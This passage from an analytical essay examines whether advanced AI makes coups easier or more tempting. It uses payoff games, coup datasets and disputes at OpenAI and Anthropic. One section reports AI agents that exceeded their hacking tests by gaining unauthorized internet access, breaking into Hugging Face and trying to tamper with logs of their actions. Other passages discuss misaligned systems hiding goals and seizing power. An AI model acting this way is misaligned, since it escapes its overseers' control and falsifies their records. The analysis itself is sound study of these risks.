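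The AI systems might report the plot themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers design AI to alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, and that companies keep and review records of how people use their systems. But copies of a system with the same training will tend to react in the same way, so a plotter using a thousand copies faces something closer to one large risk than to the thousand small ones that human recruits would pose. Adding copies of a willing system adds little danger for the plotter, but if the system is unwilling, the plotter may have no force at all.

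### When a few soldiers were enough

Some coups have needed very few people. Davidson and colleagues cite 150 soldiers who overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 who deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and 10 who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. A plotter who needs only ten soldiers would save little recruiting by replacing them with machines.

The secrecy calculation should count only people who know about a plot in advance, since only they can betray it. If all 150 soldiers in Gabon had known beforehand, and each had a 5 percent chance of betraying the plot, the chance of it staying secret would have been about 1 in 2,200. More likely, most of them learned what they were doing when their officers gave the orders. Automation may therefore reduce the number of people who could betray a plot by much less than it reduces the number of soldiers.

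Gabon is also a poor example of success. Davidson and his co-authors date the coup to 1963 and count it as successful, but it took place in February 1964, and French troops restored M'Ba within days, so it fails Powell and Thyne's seven-day test. The plotters faced little resistance from Gabon's own forces but could not keep France out.

In Singh's account, small forces win when everyone else does nothing. Davidson and colleagues add that other troops may also stay in their barracks out of confusion or inertia. In Ghana, finding the ten soldiers was easier than getting thousands of others not to intervene.

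AI might also secure that inaction. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that a plotter could succeed if 10 percent of an army's AI systems were loyal and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. His report adds that a head of state who couldn't take control of military systems might still be able to stop them from intervening. AI could also influence the remaining human officers. If most of them relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded. This would serve the same purpose as the radio broadcast in Singh's account, with the advantage that each officer would hear the news from a source they trusted.

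But machines could also be harder to bluff than people. Unlike a colonel who fears ending up on the losing side, an AI system would follow the rule its designers had chosen for a crisis, as long as nobody had tampered with it. A false claim of victory on the radio might make no difference if the rule were to defend the elected government until a court ordered otherwise. A rule to stand down whenever the authorities disagreed would give plotters what they need, because the first person to move would face no resistance, even though an army buying such systems may see it as the cautious choice.

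AI may therefore add most to the ability to stage a coup in established democracies. Coups there are rare because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. A plotter would struggle to find even a few willing battalions, let alone persuade the rest of the army to stand aside. An automated army with a badly designed chain of command could remove both obstacles. In countries where small groups of soldiers already overthrow governments, plotters have less to gain from such an army.

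### Hacking and the size of the coalition

This argument became less hypothetical in 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model like Mythos might let a few people with less expertise disrupt a country's infrastructure at a critical moment, which would once have required a team of skilled hackers.

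Chan and colleagues describe AI agents doing this kind of work without being asked. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident suggests that AI can replace some human hackers, but also that a plotter couldn't rely on such agents to follow the plan.

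Needing fewer hackers doesn't mean that a coup needs fewer people. Disrupting a government's networks doesn't install a new government, and the soldiers in Dahomey and Ghana didn't owe their success to better technicians. Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that military systems were not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking alone to enable a coup. Once armies rely on autonomous weapons, someone who hacks them could gain an armed force or disable the one that would have resisted. Until then, models like Mythos mostly replace specialists, and plotters have seldom lacked those.

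Anthropic gave Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and other companies early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could repair weaknesses before similar models became common. Early access helps defenders if they can fix their systems quickly. It also lets a private company decide who gets protection first, which is a mild form of exclusive access. If comparable models spread widely, the advantage of early access will shrink, but more groups will be able to launch attacks.

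### Taking power and keeping it

A coup may take only hours, but its leaders then have to govern. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that the army, police and intelligence services limit what a government can do. If a government mistreats its security forces, or the people they come from, those forces may overthrow it or refuse to defend it. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both limits, because machines don't resent their pay or have family in the crowds they police.

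Civil servants and workers limit governments in similar ways, as the military government that gave up power in Ghana found. If AI could run ministries, power stations and ports, a new ruler could dismiss officials who resigned in protest and wait out a general strike. In an interview that Qureshi summarizes, Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, says that people who have lost their economic power are less able to resist.

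Taxation matters for the same reason. Governments funded by oil often become less accountable to their citizens, a pattern known as the resource curse. Kulveit et al. and Davidson et al. think AI could have the same effect. A government that gets most of its revenue from people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it could ignore everyone else. But it would depend heavily on those companies, so their leaders would gain some of the bargaining power that citizens had lost.

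These changes require much more automation than a coup does. Machines need electricity, spare parts and chips, and people will run many of those supply chains for a long time. Chan and colleagues note that even AI far more capable than humans could take time to build supply chains for specialized materials. Lindsay (2023) raised an earlier doubt in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, arguing that commercial AI works well under stable institutional conditions that war may not provide. A coup could also disrupt those conditions, for example by leaving agencies with contradictory orders and unreliable information.

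Dependence on human supply chains is a weaker objection to the claim that AI could help someone seize power than to the claim that it could help them keep it. Robots that already have fuel and ammunition can take a capital in a day, while a strike by the people who make their parts might take months to have any effect. A plotter could therefore win with AI that can replace soldiers but not the rest of society. The new regime would still face the old problem of winning people's cooperation, but its army would not desert.

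Such an army would also add to ability in the wider sense that Gläßel and colleagues use, because it would make a counter-coup harder.

### From officers to commanders

AI would raise some people's ability to stage a coup and lower others'. Officers can stage coups, or block a president's self-coup, because soldiers follow them. If machines replace the soldiers, officers lose both powers to whoever commands the machines.

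Suppose an army has ten brigades, and a president needs three of them to help shut down the courts while the others stay in their barracks. If each brigade commander has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the president has a 7 percent chance of finding at least three. A general who needs three brigades to overthrow the president has the same 7 percent chance if each commander is equally likely to agree. Now suppose the army automates three brigades and makes them obey only the president. The president is certain to have enough brigades. The general has only seven commanders left to recruit, and the chance of finding three falls to 2.6 percent.

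Real commanders base their decisions partly on what other commanders do, which would probably widen the gap. Officers who knew that three brigades were certain to side with the president would be less willing to join a revolt and more willing to accept a self-coup.

Military coups may therefore become rarer as armies automate, while self-coups become more common. A fall in total coup attempts would then be a misleading sign of safety, especially in datasets that leave out self-coups. Davidson thinks mature democracies are already more vulnerable to their executives than to their armies, and that AI will add to that vulnerability. He also sees a large risk in fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, where the leader already has most of the necessary power.

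The result depends on who controls the systems, and formal rank may be a poor guide to that. The president would gain nothing if the machines were secretly loyal to the company that built them. Davidson suggests that people involved in buying and setting up military software might be better placed to change whom it obeys than the officers who use it. An army could require several officials to approve major orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, so that nobody could direct enough machines to stage a coup alone. If the three automated brigades in the example moved only with the consent of the president, the defense minister and a judge, the president would again need other people's help.

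## The case that AI raises disposition through stakes, fear and haste

A president with obedient machines still has to want to shut down the courts, and most people who could benefit from a coup never seriously consider one. Advanced AI could make them more willing by increasing the value of power, by making them afraid that a rival will take it first, or by making them think their own chance will soon pass. The increased value would tempt mainly ambitious people, while fear and haste can also move people who would rather leave things as they are.

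### A larger and longer-lasting prize

The worked example assumed that AI would double the prize, because a new ruler would no longer have to share power with allies or fear removal by them. Davidson and colleagues add that if rapid AI progress gave one country dominance over all others, a coup there could give the coup's leaders effective control of the rest of the world. They have in mind the United States today, and possibly China later. They also cite a 2023 argument by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values or institutions indefinitely.

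The value of the prize can depend heavily on how long a ruler expects to keep power. Suppose ruling is worth 10 a year, the ruler values each year 5 percent less than the one before, and the chance of losing power in any year is 10 percent. The prize is then worth roughly 10/(0.05 + 0.10), or 67. If AI cut the yearly risk of losing power to 1 percent, the prize would be worth roughly 10/(0.05 + 0.01), or 167. With the other values from the earlier example, the lowest chance of success the official would accept falls from 72 percent to 45 percent.

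A more impatient official, who discounts each year by 15 percent, would see the prize grow only from 40 to 63 and would still want odds of about 74 percent, down from 86. People also differ in what they would do with power. Ruling the world for a thousand years adds little for someone who wants palaces and flattery, because ruling one country for twenty years provides most of that. It adds a great deal for someone who wants humanity to live by a particular ideology. The larger prize should therefore matter most to people with plans for the distant future, and nobody has measured how many of them are close to power.

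The prospect of lasting power that tempts one leader to stage a coup also gives the others more to fear, because their defeat would last too. After an ordinary coup, the losers can hope for an election, a counter-coup or the ruler's death. They would have no such hope if nobody could remove the ruler and the ruler's machines would carry on the same policies after the ruler died.

### Fear that a rival will move first

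In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He was writing about nuclear weapons, but the same logic applies to any two people who could each seize a state.

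Suppose a president and the head of an AI company are in this position. If both wait, each gets 80. A leader who seizes power while the other waits gets only 70, because ruling by force is dangerous and unpleasant. The table shows one leader's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival waits | Rival seizes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader waits | 80 | −50 |
| Leader seizes | 70 | 0 |

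Let q be the chance that the rival seizes power. Waiting is worth 80(1 − q) − 50q, or 80 − 130q. Seizing is worth 70(1 − q) + 0q, or 70 − 70q. Seizing is better when

70 − 70q > 80 − 130q

which means that 60q > 10, or q > 1/6. At a 10 percent chance of a rival seizure, waiting is worth 67 and seizing 63. At 20 percent, waiting is worth 54 and seizing 56. So a leader who likes mutual restraint better than any other outcome will still seize power once the rival's chance of doing so passes one in six.

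Like Singh's ten commanders, these two leaders can settle on either of two equilibria. Both wait if each expects the other to wait, but if each expects the other to seize power, both try and end up with 0 instead of 80.

Small doubts can add up to more than one in six. Suppose the president thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company head is ambitious enough to seize power whatever happens, which is too low to make the president act. But the president also thinks that a company head without such ambitions has a 10 percent chance of misjudging the president and seizing power out of fear. This adds 9 percentage points (0.9 × 0.1), and at a total of 19 percent the president seizes power. Neither leader needs to have wanted this, and either could sincerely describe an attempt as self-defense.

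The figure of one in six comes from the two mistakes a leader can make. A leader who seizes power when the rival would have waited gets 70 instead of 80, a loss of 10. One who waits when the rival seizes power gets −50 instead of 0, a loss of 50. The tipping point is therefore 10/(10 + 50), and changing a single payoff can shift it substantially.

| What changes | New payoff | Chance of a rival seizure above which the leader seizes |
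|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 17% |
| Seizing alone brings a larger prize | 78 instead of 70 | 4% |
| Life under a rival is worse | −150 instead of −50 | 6% |
| Peace is richer | 130 instead of 80 | 55% |

If AI made a lone seizure worth more than 80, each side would have a reason to seize power even if it were sure that the other wouldn't. The political scientist James Fearon described this case in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), using two gunslingers who would each most like to kill the other by stealth. Reassurance, which can keep Schelling's householder from firing, would only make Fearon's gunslingers feel safer about shooting. Which case fits the people who lead governments and AI companies depends on their private preferences.

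The game leaves out a third choice, getting help. A company head who suspects the president can go to the courts, the legislature or the press. Suppose this is worth 75 if the president was never going to act, because a false alarm causes some trouble, and 40 if the president does try, because the institutions mostly hold. Getting help is then better than seizing power whatever the president's intentions. But if the institutions were weak, and getting help was worth −25 when the president tried, it would beat seizing power only while the risk of an attempt was below one in six. Fear of a rival is most likely to produce coups where people don't trust anyone else to stop the rival. Machines that obey one person would weaken that trust, so the changes in ability described in the previous section would also make people more afraid.

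### A window that may close

Fearon also explained why a side that is growing weaker may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. War destroys what both sides value, so there is usually a division of the spoils that both would prefer to fighting. But a deal lasts only if the stronger side has a reason to keep it. A declining side knows that its rival will demand better terms later, and it may fight now to avoid having to accept them. Fearon called this a commitment problem, in which two sides can't reach a bargain they would both prefer because one can't be trusted to honor it. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell (not the Powell of the coup dataset) argued that the danger comes from shifts in power that are large and fast compared with the losses from fighting.

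When an army is replacing its soldiers with machines, its generals can see that they are about to lose their power, which gives them a reason to act soon. Suppose that control of the government is worth 100, of which 10 comes this year and 90 comes later. A general who attempts a coup loses 10, whether or not it succeeds. The chance of success today is 60 percent, so an attempt is worth 0.60 × 100 − 10, or 50. Next year, after automation, the chance will be 20 percent and an attempt will be worth 0.20 × 90 − 10, or 8.

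The president would like to buy the general's loyalty. But even if the president hands over everything that power brings this year, the general gets 10 now and terms worth 8 later, a total of 18. The president can promise more for later years but will have no reason to pay once the machines are in place, so the general attempts a coup now.

If automation reduced the general's chance of success only to 58 percent in the first year, an attempt next year would be worth about 42. Adding this year's 10 would make waiting worth 52, and the two could reach a deal. In this example, a deal is impossible if the chance falls below about 56 percent. Two countries could therefore end up with identical robot armies, but the one that built its army in a year would run a much greater risk of a coup along the way than the one that took twenty.

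Military coups may become more common before the decline predicted earlier, because officers who expect to lose their power to automation have a reason to use it while they can.

A company with a temporary technological lead faces a similar deadline. If its rivals will catch up in three months, its leaders have to decide before then what to do with the lead. Presidents near the end of their last term, or facing a legislature about to pass strict rules for military AI, also have less to gain from waiting. In each case the pressure depends on what people expect. A general who thinks useful combat robots are thirty years away has no reason to hurry, and expectations about AI progress vary widely.

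AI might supply some remedies for commitment problems. The president could give a court and the legislature a veto over the machines, which would make a promise to the general more believable. The technology that Finnveden and his co-authors describe could preserve a power-sharing agreement just as well as it could preserve a dictatorship. But somebody would have to build those guarantees before the balance of power shifted, and the side gaining strength has little reason to help.

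### Grievances and the wish to prevent a catastrophe

Finer held that officers need a mood as well as a motive to stage a coup, and social turmoil could create that mood. If AI put many people out of work, soldiers would see it happen to their own families and towns. Officers might resent a government that had made their skills obsolete, as Egypt's officers resented their government after the defeat of 1948. Turmoil also makes governments depend more on their soldiers, as Stresemann's did in 1923, so it could raise the ability to stage a coup as well as the disposition to try.

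Grievances of this kind matter only while armies depend on human soldiers. The most dangerous period may come after AI has disrupted the economy but before it has replaced the infantry. Once it has, soldiers' anger would matter less, and turmoil would be more useful to presidents, who could cite it to justify emergency powers.

So far the clearest sign of unrest is public alarm about AI itself. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI could cause human extinction. This alarm could turn into contempt for a government if people came to think that their leaders had ignored the danger.

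Some people who build AI share this alarm. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Someone who believes this might see seizing power as a way to save people.

But believing that AI is dangerous doesn't by itself make a coup more attractive. The official in the earlier example would at first accept no less than a 60 percent chance of success. Suppose the official comes to think there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe with a value of −1,000. If the chance is the same whoever rules, the expected value of every outcome falls by 100 and the official's threshold stays at 60 percent. The threshold falls to 50 percent if the official thinks their own rule would cut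 the risk to 6 percent, and to 40 percent if they think it would remove the risk entirely.

This official is motivated by confidence in their own judgment. That confidence may be misplaced, since a coup could itself make a catastrophe more likely, for instance by putting untested systems in charge of an army. An official who took this risk seriously would want better odds than before.

### What makes people hold back

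AI could also make people less willing to attempt a coup. If it makes a country much richer, everyone has more to lose from upsetting the existing order. In the game, when the payoff for peace rose from 80 to 130, the tipping point rose from 17 to 55 percent. However, that assumed a coup would destroy the new wealth, leaving the payoff from seizing alone at 70. If the usurper could keep the wealth, that payoff would rise to 120 and the tipping point would stay at 17 percent. An economy that runs largely on AI might be easier to steal than one that needs millions of willing workers.

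Leaders of AI companies also have lawful ways to become rich and influential. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anyone with a large stake in such a company can legally fund campaigns, advise governments and shape the technology. This makes an illegal seizure of power less attractive, though lawful influence could later give them the ability to stage one.

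People with that much to lose would also suffer more if they failed. If the official's loss from failure rose from 100 to 300, they would want an 80 percent chance of success instead of 60 percent. AI might weaken this deterrent as well, because a plotter with no human accomplices could abandon a plan halfway without leaving anyone who might reveal it.

A plotter also has to trust the AI. Davidson and his co-authors think people are less likely to use AI systems for a coup if the systems are obviously misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. But some systems might hide such goals, and a coup that relied on them could succeed until the systems seized power themselves. Misalignment that plotters didn't notice wouldn't deter them, even though it would make a coup worse.

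Some company leaders seem to take the danger seriously. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the company doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself. Someone who believes this has a strong reason not to entrust a coup to such models, but that reason might not restrain someone who fears a rival's AI more than their own.

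Davidson and his co-authors argue that even very powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against AI-enabled coups, since none of them can know who would win. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in development, which is consistent with a preference for mutual restraint. But such calls are easy to make, and a company that was falling behind would also have reason to make them.

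### OpenAI's founders and the fear of a dictator

Private emails are better evidence of what AI leaders fear than public appeals, and a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI has made some available, including an exchange reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. In that case, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." Altman suggested a project that would support all regulation and whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and the two founded OpenAI with others that December.

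In September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating a new company structure. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Elon Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he had also said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. Sutskever and Brockman feared that he would later keep control, whatever he intended in 2017. Psychologists have tried to test in experiments whether power changes people in this way.

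Musk was worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and the founders had set out to keep AGI out of his hands. Sutskever and Brockman shared that worry, but they concluded that it would also be a mistake to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. The company posed the same problem as the gun in Schelling's example of the householder, which one person carries for protection but which threatens everyone else in the room.

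The email also bears on ability. Musk had told the two men that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on its way to AGI. Davidson and his co-authors made a similar argument about soldiers and engineers eight years later.

Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. They wrote that they didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, or how AGI related to his political goals. They also admitted that they hadn't raised the question of control earlier because they hoped for a financial return.

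Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. The earlier proposal, he said, was no longer under consideration. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Neither man answered the charge that he wanted too much control.

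Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, and he accused Altman and Altman's top deputy of turning to moneymaking behind his back. The trial also produced evidence of other struggles over the company. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports that after the 2017 exchange Musk suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The court also saw texts from 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. In them, Altman repeatedly pleaded to attend the board's meetings and was refused.

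The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict does not settle whose account of the founders' motives was right.

People in a negotiation have reasons to exaggerate their fears, and accusing a partner of wanting to be a dictator is a strong bargaining move. Still, these emails show that fear of a rival helped create OpenAI, and that fear of one founder's control shaped the fight over how to run it. The founders worried about a dictatorship that would come from owning the most powerful technology in the world, and the emails contain no plan to break the law or displace a government.

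### Anthropic and the commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer includes a unilateral commitment to pause.

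The company's main reason, given in the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One of its executives told *TIME* that making unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

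Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that found the highest standard of security against model theft was not currently possible.

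Under the new policy, Anthropic says it would still delay if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, for as long as it kept a significant lead. It says it would also delay if all its competitors had strong safety measures and it needed time to match them. This closely resembles the preferences in the worked game, where a leader is content to wait while the rival is unable or unwilling to move, but not while the rival might. However, Anthropic is deciding whether to race, not whether to seize a state.

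Fear of competitors is also a convenient reason for a company to give, because when rivals are close behind, a company would race whether it feared them or only wanted money. With a clear lead, Anthropic could stop if it had been racing out of fear, but would keep going if it only wanted money. What it did then would therefore be much better evidence of its motives than its explanation of the change.

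The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The dispute grew in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power, and they call on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good." More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

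*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports three specific charges that the Center also made. They are that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge has some support, because Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market debut that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The same kind of confidence lowered the official's threshold in the catastrophe example.

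Amodei had already answered similar criticism in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended the change to the pause commitment as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier, and listed sacrifices it had made for safety, such as supporting a California AI law when regulation was unpopular and delaying the release of Claude Mythos. He also conceded that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes. He agreed that one item, an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", "could have been handled better".

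Amodei wrote in late November, in response to an Axios article rather than the statement, that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He added that limits on AI's ability to improve itself may be desirable, but didn't say where to set them.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, raises a different objection to the argument that a careful company should race because careless ones will do so anyway. Writing under his online name in So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because one expects to do it more safely than a competitor. But he thinks anyone who takes on that task has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to require it. In terms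 of the game, a leader who really prefers mutual restraint should work hard to make it possible, for instance by seeking rules that bind every company.

Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate much of AI research, AI companies adopt controls that would restrict even their chief executives from getting around company rules on the use of their models. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by insiders. Controls like these would reduce the ability of leaders and other insiders to stage a coup, in case their disposition turned out to be worse than their colleagues believed.

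The dispute is strong evidence that fear of rivals drives companies to race, or at least that their leaders find it a persuasive reason to do so. It is not evidence that anyone at Anthropic wants to overthrow a government. The statement accuses the company of amassing power, but the conduct it describes (building AI, marketing it and lobbying) is commercial and political.

Fear strong enough to make someone race may be far too weak to make them attempt a coup, because racing is legal and the penalty for a failed coup can be life in prison. Suppose this danger lowers the payoff from seizing power alone from 70 to 20, and the payoff when both leaders try from 0 to −30. The tipping point is then 60/(60 + 20), so a leader would wait unless the chance of a rival's coup was above 75 percent. But the danger of punishment depends on the chance of failure. If AI made success nearly certain, the payoffs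 would move back toward 70 and 0, and fear that had led only to racing could be enough for a coup.

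## What coup statistics and the mechanization of armies suggest

Statistics on past coup attempts give a rough idea of how much officers responded to their odds of success and how much to their pay, grievances and fears. Some also cover armies that replaced some soldiers with machines, though these were tanks rather than AI systems.

### Paying soldiers and dividing them

Rulers can try to reduce the disposition to stage a coup by spending more on each soldier, or the ability to stage one by counterbalancing, setting up a separate armed force, such as a presidential guard, to check the army. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) explains that plotters then have to win over the other force or fight it.

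Powell tested both methods in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), using worldwide data from 1961 to 2000 and a selection model, which estimates attempts and outcomes together. Both methods deterred attempts, and the characteristics of the military mattered far more than the state of the economy. This evidence suggests that ability and disposition both affect whether soldiers attempt a coup.

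The result changed when Powell extended the data to 2008 in *Coups and Conflict*, a dissertation covering 151 countries. Higher spending per soldier still deterred attempts. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of spending cut the yearly chance of an attempt from 3.3 to 1.9 percent. None of three measures of counterbalancing had a clear effect on attempts, but they did affect whether attempts succeeded. The same move on one of these measures cut an attempt's chance of success from 69 to 36 percent. These data suggest that disposition influences whether soldiers attempt a coup and that ability influences whether the attempt succeeds.

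That is odd if plotters weigh their chances, since officers who know that a rival force has halved their odds should try less often. But they may not know, because plotters work in secret and can't safely ask the presidential guard which side it would take. Or rulers may set up guards where they already fear a coup. The guards might then deter many attempts, but the countries that have them would also have the most would-be plotters, and the two effects could cancel out in the statistics.

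Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko fits the second explanation. In 1966 pressure from the army's commanders led Mobutu to dismiss his prime minister, Leonard Mulamba. Mobutu came to fear the army and built up rival units, and by 1980 Zaire ranked in the top tenth of countries for counterbalancing. Spending per soldier also rose, from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975. Mobutu held power for over thirty years, but because he used both methods at once, we can't tell which one worked. Powell (2017) cites several other studies in which counterbalancing made coups less likely, so the dissertation's result may be the exception.

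The finding that the army matters more than the economy also depends on which variables the model includes. When Powell left out spending per soldier, the chance of a coup attempt rose from 2.2 to 3.5 percent as national wealth fell from the 80th to the 20th percentile. When he included it, wealth had no clear effect. Powell concludes that earlier studies may have overstated the importance of wealth. But wealth may prevent coups because rich countries can afford to spend more on each soldier. If so, holding that spending constant hides the effect of wealth.

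### Sixty-six causes and three million regressions

Researchers can often get a different result by controlling for different factors. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) looked for causes of coups that hold up whichever other factors a model includes. They took 66 proposed causes from 42 studies and tested them on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011.

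Their method, extreme bounds analysis, repeats a regression with different combinations of factors. Every regression contained the same seven variables, which measured income, economic growth, democracy, whether the country had had a coup before and how long ago the last one was. They then added the factor they were testing and up to three of the other 58 factors. They ran more than three million regressions and called a factor robust if at least 90 percent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

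Most factors failed, including income, democracy and every characteristic of the military, such as its size, its spending per soldier and the number of rival forces. The table lists the main factors that passed. Gassebner and colleagues start from nearly the same decision rule we used earlier and assign each factor to the part of the rule it seems to affect most. The last column gives another plausible reading.

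| What goes with more coup attempts | Main reading by Gassebner and colleagues | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Slow economic growth | Ability: plotters expect people to accept a new government | Disposition: officers have less to lose |
| An earlier coup, especially a recent one | Ability: it shows that plotters can work together | Disposition: the grudges behind it remain |
| Government crises, purges and strikes | Ability: instability helps plotters to coordinate | Disposition: officers fear for their careers or their country |
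| Few democracies nearby | Ability: neighbors are less likely to shun a new regime | Disposition: the new rulers keep more trade and aid |
| Insecure property rights | Disposition: a ruler can take more | Ability: weak institutions put up less resistance |

Gassebner and colleagues interpret most of the robust factors as affecting ability. But each factor could also work through disposition, so counting entries in the middle column would do little to show whether ability or disposition matters more. Repression is even harder to classify. Gassebner and colleagues expected it to deter plotters by raising the penalty for failure, yet repressive governments faced more attempts. In the decision rule, repression may lower the value of waiting more than it raises the penalty for failure. Rulers may also use repression in response to existing plots.

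The researchers measured growth in the year before a coup, but they did not apply the same delay to crises, purges and strikes. If a ruler survived a coup in March and purged the army in April, that case would therefore help make purges look like a cause of coups.

The factors that count toward ability here also differ greatly from the kind of ability that AI might provide. They reflect how weak a government looks, much like Finer's opportunity, rather than what plotters can do for themselves. For example, a recession may convince a plotter's fellow colonels that nobody will defend the president, but it doesn't give the plotter any more tanks.

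Gassebner and colleagues warn that a factor can fail their test and still matter. They also looked only at whether coups were attempted, so they don't contradict Powell's finding that counterbalancing makes coups fail. They do disagree with Powell about spending per soldier, his best evidence that disposition matters. It had a strong effect in Powell's models, but not consistently across the combinations that Gassebner and colleagues tried.

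### Does someone always want to rebel?

Some researchers who study civil wars go much further and argue that ability is nearly all that matters. In *Beyond greed and grievance*, Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner (2009) propose the feasibility hypothesis, "that where a rebellion is feasible it will occur." On this view, some people always have a reason to fight, and wars are rare because few of them can raise an army. The Tamil Tigers, a fairly small rebel group in Sri Lanka, spent an estimated $200 million to $350 million a year, while Britain's Conservative Party, with far richer supporters, spent about $50 million.

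Collier and colleagues analyzed 71 outbreaks of civil war between 1965 and 2004. They compare two imaginary countries that are average in most respects. The first is flat, has half the usual share of young men and has the military protection that France gave its former African colonies. The second is as mountainous as Nepal, has twice the usual share of young men and has no such protection. They estimate the risk of civil war within five years at 0.6 percent in the first and 32.9 percent in the second. Inequality and political rights, which might be expected to affect people's motives, had no significant effect.

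The comparison is less conclusive than it looks. In the main model, the effects of mountains and of young men both fall short of the usual standards of statistical significance. Both could also reflect motives, because mountain regions may be unusually poor and older people may exploit the young. Collier and colleagues concede that theirs is "not a fully convincing test." French protection is their best evidence, since it cut the estimated risk from 8.2 to 2.6 percent and they could think of no way it would have changed people's motives. This fits the coup in Gabon, where the plotters beat the president's own forces but not the French.

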